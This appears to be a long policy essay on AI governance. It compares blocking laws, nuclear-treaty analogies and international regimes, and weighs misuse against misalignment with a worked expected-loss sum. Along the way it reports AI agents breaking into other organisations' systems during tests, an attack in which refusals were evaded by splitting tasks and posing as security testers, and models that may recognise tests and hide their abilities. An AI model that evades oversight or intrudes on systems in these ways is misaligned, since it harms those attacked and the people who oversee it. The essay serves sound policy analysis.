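Keeping AI from outsiders becomes more complicated when some of them are members of the consortium. The consortium could keep the weights at one site and let members use the models remotely, but foreign scientists would still learn how to train them. If the arrangement collapsed, those scientists could take that knowledge home to a hostile state. The consortium would therefore be better at keeping AI from terrorists than from rival governments.

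An early attempt to share nuclear technology shows how hard it is to agree on who gives up their advantage first. In 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were operating, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed. A leader in AI would similarly have to choose between handing over its best models before it could trust the inspectors and keeping those models while asking rivals to accept inspection.

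### Laws that let a government block a model

A government can pass a law without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty. A licensing law requires a developer to show that its model is safe before going ahead, while a blocking law lets the developer go ahead unless the government shows that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which was circulating in Congress by October 2026, would be a blocking law.

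Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives the same thresholds and describes the bill as an early, private draft, so the thresholds may change.

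The bill would cover misuse and loss of control with one procedure. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

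This procedure suits misuse better than misalignment. An evaluator can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen and show the judge the results. With a misaligned model, convincing evidence may not exist until the model does something harmful. OpenAI's warning signs in May were messages between agents and unauthorised internet access, which might not have convinced a judge of an imminent threat to more than 50 people. A 72-hour deadline also doesn't help if nobody recognises the danger, and OpenAI didn't trace July's attack to its own agents until the attack was over.

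The draft's reach inside a company is also doubtful. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the underlying ideas. Developers' risk reports would cover internal models substantially riskier than the ones they sold, but the proposed remedies are fines, bans on deploying further models, and limits on models customers already use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise calls for government authority to "block or deter" deployment. The framework lists automated AI research among the risks developers must assess, but the reported triggers for blocking a model do not include it.

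The rival FRONTIER Act would give officials more power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

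Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting such powers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic is one of the companies its draft would regulate, and that export restrictions took two of its models offline in June. Those restrictions also show why a judge might be useful, since the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. As a compromise for imminent dangers, Anthropic's framework includes a temporary order that takes effect at once but lapses unless a court upholds it, which would allow a fast response while providing a check on abuse.

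Some bills would not cover the incidents that prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in involved an unreleased model and began during a structured test.

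The proposals also differ in which developers they cover. Anthropic's framework applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and lets officials raise it but not lower it. A threshold that can only rise suits Toner's frontier target, but it can miss later models that reach a fixed ability, such as help with smallpox, with less compute. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that governments may eventually need a threshold based on abilities.

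All of these were still proposals at the start of December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would bring the bill closer to what is needed to address misalignment, but her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to them. Even the strongest American law would leave Chinese developers free to train and publish whatever models they liked.

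### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars countries without nuclear weapons from getting them and commits those that have them to restraint. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them (Article I). The other members agree not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of their nuclear material (Article III). In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member commits to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming (Article VI).

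The denial half has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only cause of this record, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991.

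Restraint by the nuclear powers has a poorer record. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. Those agreements had numerical limits and their own inspections, which Article VI lacks. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. None of the five recognised powers has disarmed, and China is enlarging its arsenal.

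An AI agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably repeat its imbalance. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, because the fear was that they would build some. The treaty doesn't require the nuclear powers to accept inspections, but misalignment may begin in their AI counterparts, the countries with the most advanced systems. To cover both dangers, an AI agreement would have to limit and inspect the leading developers from its first day. If it only promised negotiations on limits, these would be easy to postpone once other countries had given up their own projects.

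MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by having American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs in both countries. It also makes withdrawal less attractive than it is under the nuclear treaty, whose members can leave on three months' notice and keep what they have built. A country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

The leading AI powers have a stronger selfish reason for restraint than the nuclear powers had, because a misaligned AI threatens its owner as well as other countries, while a country's bombs mainly threaten others. That could make a limit easier to accept, but only for governments that believe the danger is real.

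### Coverage of the five designs

The ratings below assume that each regime works as its supporters intend. For domestic law, they refer to Anthropic's draft bill.

| Regime | Keeps future dangerous models from outsiders | Protects against models already released | Binds every leading developer | Lets outsiders stop training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Covered: nobody trains them | Missed: existing copies still work, though defenders gain time | Covered: the limits ignore reputation and nationality | Covered: inspectors can stop dangerous work |
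| National project | Covered while its lead lasts: one guarded project holds the strongest models | Missed: better security can't recall old copies | Partly: American companies merge, but foreign rivals keep racing | Missed: the government that could stop the project runs it |
| Sabotage with nonproliferation | Partly: controls hinder terrorists, but a superpower could steal the weights | Partly: stockpiles and tougher infrastructure reduce the harm | Partly: superpowers restrain each other's races, but may tolerate slow progress towards misaligned AI | Partly: rivals can sabotage a project, but may overlook dangers that don't threaten their power |
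| Joint international project | Partly: one site guards the weights, but rival members learn the methods | Missed: the project doesn't control old copies | Partly: members work together, but other developers need a separate ban | Partly: member states can object, but they share an interest in success |
| Domestic blocking law | Partly: a judge can block an American release, but not a foreign one | Missed: a court order can't delete downloaded copies | Partly: good intentions earn no exemption, but foreign developers escape | Partly: a judge needs proof of imminent harm, and the power over internal use is unclear |

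## Choosing when it is unclear which danger is larger

None of these regimes covers every gap, so the choice between them depends partly on whether misuse or misalignment is likely to do more harm. Nobody has measured that. The evidence on misuse comes from experiments with volunteers, hacking tests and a few real attacks. The evidence on misalignment is mostly developers' judgements about their own models, which are much harder to quantify.

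### Evidence on misuse

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps, using a virus that doesn't normally cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

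The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

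The trial is a reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most novices into virologists, but it is a weaker guide to the present danger. The volunteers had older models, though they also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

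The use of AI for hacking is already documented. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers avoided refusals by splitting the attack into harmless-looking steps and posing as security testers. Claude also made some things up, including passwords that didn't work.

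Those hackers were probably capable of serious attacks already, so the case is stronger evidence that AI extends what skilled attackers can do than that it creates new attackers. Tests suggest AI is quickly getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. OpenAI reported that month that its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 per cent between August and November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no sign that the model can invent new kinds of attack. But in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

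### Evidence on misalignment

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". It adds that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI has not lastingly doubled the company's pace of development.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the low rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did have such misalignment, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the belief that no such misalignment exists.

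The claims could also fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognised the tests could hide both its abilities and its aims in them, which would make two of the claims wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic's past ratings of the risk from its own models are a reason for caution. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it called the risk of harmful actions by the model itself "very low but not negligible". That assessment excluded deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic didn't yet know that an early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described the risk from Fable 5, a comparable model, as very low. On 1 September, Anthropic raised the rating for its newest models from very low to low, citing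 greater uncertainty after the break-ins during its own tests.

Opus 5.5 then got the best score so far on Anthropic's main alignment test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the testing now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but still has limits. The rating stayed at low, which seems right because the earlier tests had given no warning of the behaviour that had changed it.

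Outsiders have checked this reasoning only in part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It asked for some changes, but METR says these were minor and didn't change its conclusions. Such a review can find flaws in an argument, but it can't show that the underlying measurements are correct.

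Experts who look beyond one company's models disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research for an international panel, found that some consider it implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. The 2026 edition reported much the same disagreement and added that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

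### A survey that covers both dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, with misuse and misalignment as separate items. The experts answered three times in late 2025 and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

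On average, they gave a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies took no new measures, and a 12 per cent chance with practical, cost-effective measures. For misalignment, the figures were about 17 and 9 per cent. They rated a further category, dangerous capabilities, as high as weapons and cyberattacks, but it covers harm from either misuse or misalignment, so it doesn't help compare the two.

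These figures put misuse slightly ahead, but they are weak evidence of which danger is larger in total. The top of the scale groups a cyberattack that costs $100 billion together with human extinction. The five-year horizon leaves out later systems, which most worry people like the researchers at MIRI. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who specialise in AI risk may overestimate it.

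Some experts would reject the choice between these two dangers. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent thought that companies using AI unethically were a more pressing problem than AI destroying humanity. Another was more worried about harms that build up slowly, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. A regime chosen only by comparing misuse with misalignment could leave both of these problems unaddressed.

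### Four views of the two dangers

MIRI's position depends on which disasters humanity could recover from. Scher and colleagues expect that AI might cause wars, economic collapse, engineered pandemics or extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive these and would not survive losing control of superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already act against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They add that people who don't fear misalignment might still support a halt because it would also reduce misuse.

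Scher and colleagues cite developers' inability to solve easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks or stopping models from lying to users, as evidence that alignment is hard. Lying supports their case better than jailbreaks do, because a jailbroken model is usually following instructions from someone other than its developer. Jailbreaks are therefore at least as much a reason to worry about misuse as about misalignment.

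Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take nearly the opposite view in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. A developer can inspect every weight, rerun a model in the same situation as often as needed, and use training to change it directly. They also argue that a model should learn human values early, because those values appear throughout the training text. Each generation of controllable AI could then help control the next. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against their view, although those models weren't trying to take over anything.

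Even a misaligned AI might not seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who doubts that extreme power is more useful than moderate power for most goals. Seizing it has drawbacks, and an AI might do better by working on its goal directly. They reply that a much more capable AI might find power easy to get, and could seek it while also working on its goal directly. An AI whose goal had no limit in time or space could also use almost unlimited resources. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of competing habits instead of a single goal. They answer that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would have to plan, and would learn through planning how useful power is. They regard the danger as credible, but don't claim to have proved it.

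Like Toner, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, doubt that anyone can keep AI from outsiders for long, and would rather make society resilient. They also worry that trying to restrict AI would leave society dependent on a few companies. They would put more protection where attacks happen. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud when the message arrives.

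Hendrycks and colleagues agree that technologies which favour defenders should spread widely. But they think AI often favours attackers, both in biology and in attacks on power and water companies, which may take years to fix known software flaws. They want restrictions for dangers of that kind.

They also say that rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI "call for more than a single remedy". They reject a hands-off policy because it assumes defenders have the advantage, and a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They think a national monopoly would provoke rivals to attack it. They take misalignment seriously, and expect that people would probably lose control if AI took over AI research at full speed. They rely on deterrence because they doubt states would keep promises to stop.

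Belrose and Pope therefore disagree with MIRI mainly about how large the danger from misalignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that denial removes much of the danger from misuse, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty could restrain frontier AI development unless it were backed by threats. A simple sum shows how each disagreement affects the choice.

### A break-even sum with invented numbers

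Let M be the expected loss from misalignment if governments do nothing more, and U the expected loss from misuse. An expected loss is the sum, over all possible disasters, of the chance of each one multiplied by the harm it would do. The percentages below are invented.

Suppose that denying outsiders access removes 60 per cent of U. It also adds 10 per cent to M, perhaps because rivals race harder and fewer independent researchers can study the models. The remaining loss is 0.4U + 1.1M. Suppose that binding the frontier removes 70 per cent of M and 30 per cent of U, since nobody can misuse a model that was never trained. The remaining loss is then 0.7U + 0.3M. Denial is better if it leaves less:

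0.4U + 1.1M < 0.7U + 0.3M

Subtracting 0.4U and 0.3M from both sides gives 0.8M < 0.3U, and dividing by 0.3 gives roughly U > 2.7M. Misuse must be much the larger danger because denial is only 30 percentage points better than binding against misuse, but 80 points worse against misalignment.

If denial removes only 40 per cent of U, its advantage against misuse shrinks to 10 percentage points. The condition becomes 0.8M < 0.1U, or U > 8M. Cutting denial's effect by a third triples the threshold. Such a cut could happen without any change in policy, because denial becomes less effective as dangerous abilities get cheaper to reproduce.

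The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Changed input | Denial is better if |
|---|---|
| None | U is above 2.7M |
| Denial removes 80% of U | U is above 1.6M |
| Denial removes 40% of U | U is above 8M |
| Denial removes 30% of U or less | Never |
| Denial adds nothing to M | U is above 2.3M |
| Binding removes only 35% of M | U is above 1.5M |
| Binding removes none of U | U is above 1.3M |

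Small changes in the assumed effects of each regime can change which one is better, and nobody knows those effects to within ten percentage points. If M is 100 and U is 200, denial leaves a loss of 190 and binding leaves 170, so binding is better. But any one of three changes would make them tie: denial removes 70 per cent of U instead of 60, binding removes 50 per cent of M instead of 70, or binding removes 20 per cent of U instead of 30. If any of these changes is larger, denial is better.

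If the two catastrophes were equally bad, U would be about 1.2 times M by the estimates in Saeri and colleagues' survey, and binding would be better. Denial would be better only if the misuse catastrophe did more than twice as much harm as the other.

If the harms were equal, someone who accepts Belrose and Pope's figure of 1 per cent would favour denial. But if a takeover killed all 8 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of one would mean 80 million expected deaths. Even with the survey's 21 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe, that catastrophe would have to kill about a billion people before U exceeded 2.7 times M. This calculation ignores that the two estimates cover different periods. It also lets one small probability, which nobody can check, decide the question. MIRI would accept that, but a government might reasonably want better evidence before acting.

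Someone who can't decide between two views should average M and U separately and then take the ratio, rather than average the ratios. Suppose there is an even chance that M is 200 and U is 100, or that M is 10 and U is 200. The average of M is 105 and the average of U is 150, so the correct ratio of U to M is about 1.4 and binding is better. Averaging the two ratios, 0.5 and 20, gives a little over 10, which wrongly favours denial. Denial is much better than binding if misalignment is a small danger, but its advantage in that case is smaller than its disadvantage in the other.

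### Adding costs, and combining the regimes

The comparison so far has assumed that neither regime has drawbacks. Denial requires spending on security and customer checks, and it shuts out harmless users and researchers. Binding the frontier delays new medicines and economic growth, and the leading country may lose its advantage. With M at 100 and U at 200, doing nothing leaves a loss of 300. Denial is therefore worthwhile only if it causes losses of less than 110, and binding only if it causes losses of less than 130. The two tie if binding causes 20 more in losses than denial. People who expect AI to bring enormous benefits soon will assign a much larger loss to binding, and may favour denial even if they agree with others about both dangers.

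A government can also use both binding and denial. If each regime removes its usual share of whatever loss the other leaves, the combined loss is 89, with M falling to 33 and U to 56, compared with 170 for binding alone. But denying chips to a rival may make it less willing to accept limits. If denial halves what binding achieves, the combined loss is about 140. If denial destroys the agreement, only denial is left and the loss is 190. Ignoring costs, adding denial is still worthwhile with these numbers unless the chance of destroying the agreement is above about 80 per cent. A government could lower that chance by concentrating denial on terrorists and published weights, which a rival state has less reason to resent than a ban on chips.

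The sum treats M and U as separate, but progress on alignment can reduce one and increase the other, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. The sum doesn't show who would suffer the losses or gain power. It also can't determine how much worse extinction is than a disaster that kills most people, because that depends on how much weight future generations deserve, which better data would not settle.

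### What to do before the answer is clear

A government that doesn't know which danger is larger should be most careful about steps it can't reverse. It can release a model's weights next year if it turns out to have been too cautious, but it can't recall weights that are already public. Similarly, a developer can resume training after a pause but may not be able to regain control of an AI that has escaped. Delay can still do harm, especially to patients waiting for a treatment that AI could help find.

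Some measures make sense whichever danger is larger. Securing model weights and being able to halt a model reduce both dangers. Outbreak monitoring and faster software repairs help defend against attacks, and even someone sure that misalignment is the larger danger should want them, because models that can help with an attack are already public or soon will be.

Better measurement is also worthwhile, because the effort is small compared with the harm of choosing the wrong regime. By a standard calculation, a repeat of the biology trial with current models would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. For misalignment, one team could train a model to have a hidden aim and ask another team to find it. Anthropic already uses experience with deliberately flawed training as part of its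 argument, and independent teams could run such tests without telling the searchers whether there was anything to find.

Other measures are worth preparing but not yet using. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describe tools that policymakers can use today to prepare for future loss of control. Scher and colleagues want the text and methods of an agreement to be ready when world leaders decide to act, because negotiating them from scratch would take too long. A government could therefore train inspectors, list large data centres and pass a law letting it stop a training run in an emergency, without capping training now. For misuse, it could draft the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against publishing expert-level virology models, and agree with other countries on how to test for that skill. Preparing gives up far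 less than a halt would, but it helps only if someone has the authority to act and a reason to use it in time.

That makes it important to decide in advance which observations would change the policy. The table links some of them to the sum.

| Observation | Effect on the sum | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with current models do far better in a larger biology trial | Raises U | More denial, starting with biology |
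| A small group uses AI for an attack that was previously beyond it | Raises U | More denial along the route it used |
| An open-weight model gains the same dangerous skill | Raises U, but lowers the share that denial can remove | More spending on defences |
| Evaluators discover a model's hidden aim only by luck | Raises M | Tighter limits on training and internal use |
| AI doubles the pace of AI research for several months | Raises M and leaves less time to test each model | Tighter limits, starting with automated research |
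| Independent teams reliably find hidden aims in blind tests | Lowers M | Looser limits on developers who pass |
| The United States and China let inspectors count their chips | Raises the share of M that binding removes | A cap on training becomes more attractive |
| Intelligence agencies find large secret data centres | Lowers the share of M that binding removes | More weight on denial and defences |

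The third row is easy to misread because people will call for stricter denial when an open-weight model shows an alarming new ability, even though denial can no longer do much about that ability.

The public will learn of several of these observations only if a developer reports them. Anthropic, for example, measures for itself whether AI has doubled its pace of development, and a company that expects a doubling to bring tighter limits has a reason to choose a measure that shows less than that. A government that intends to act on such a number should have its own staff check how the company calculates it, and should agree on the method before the number gets close to the threshold.
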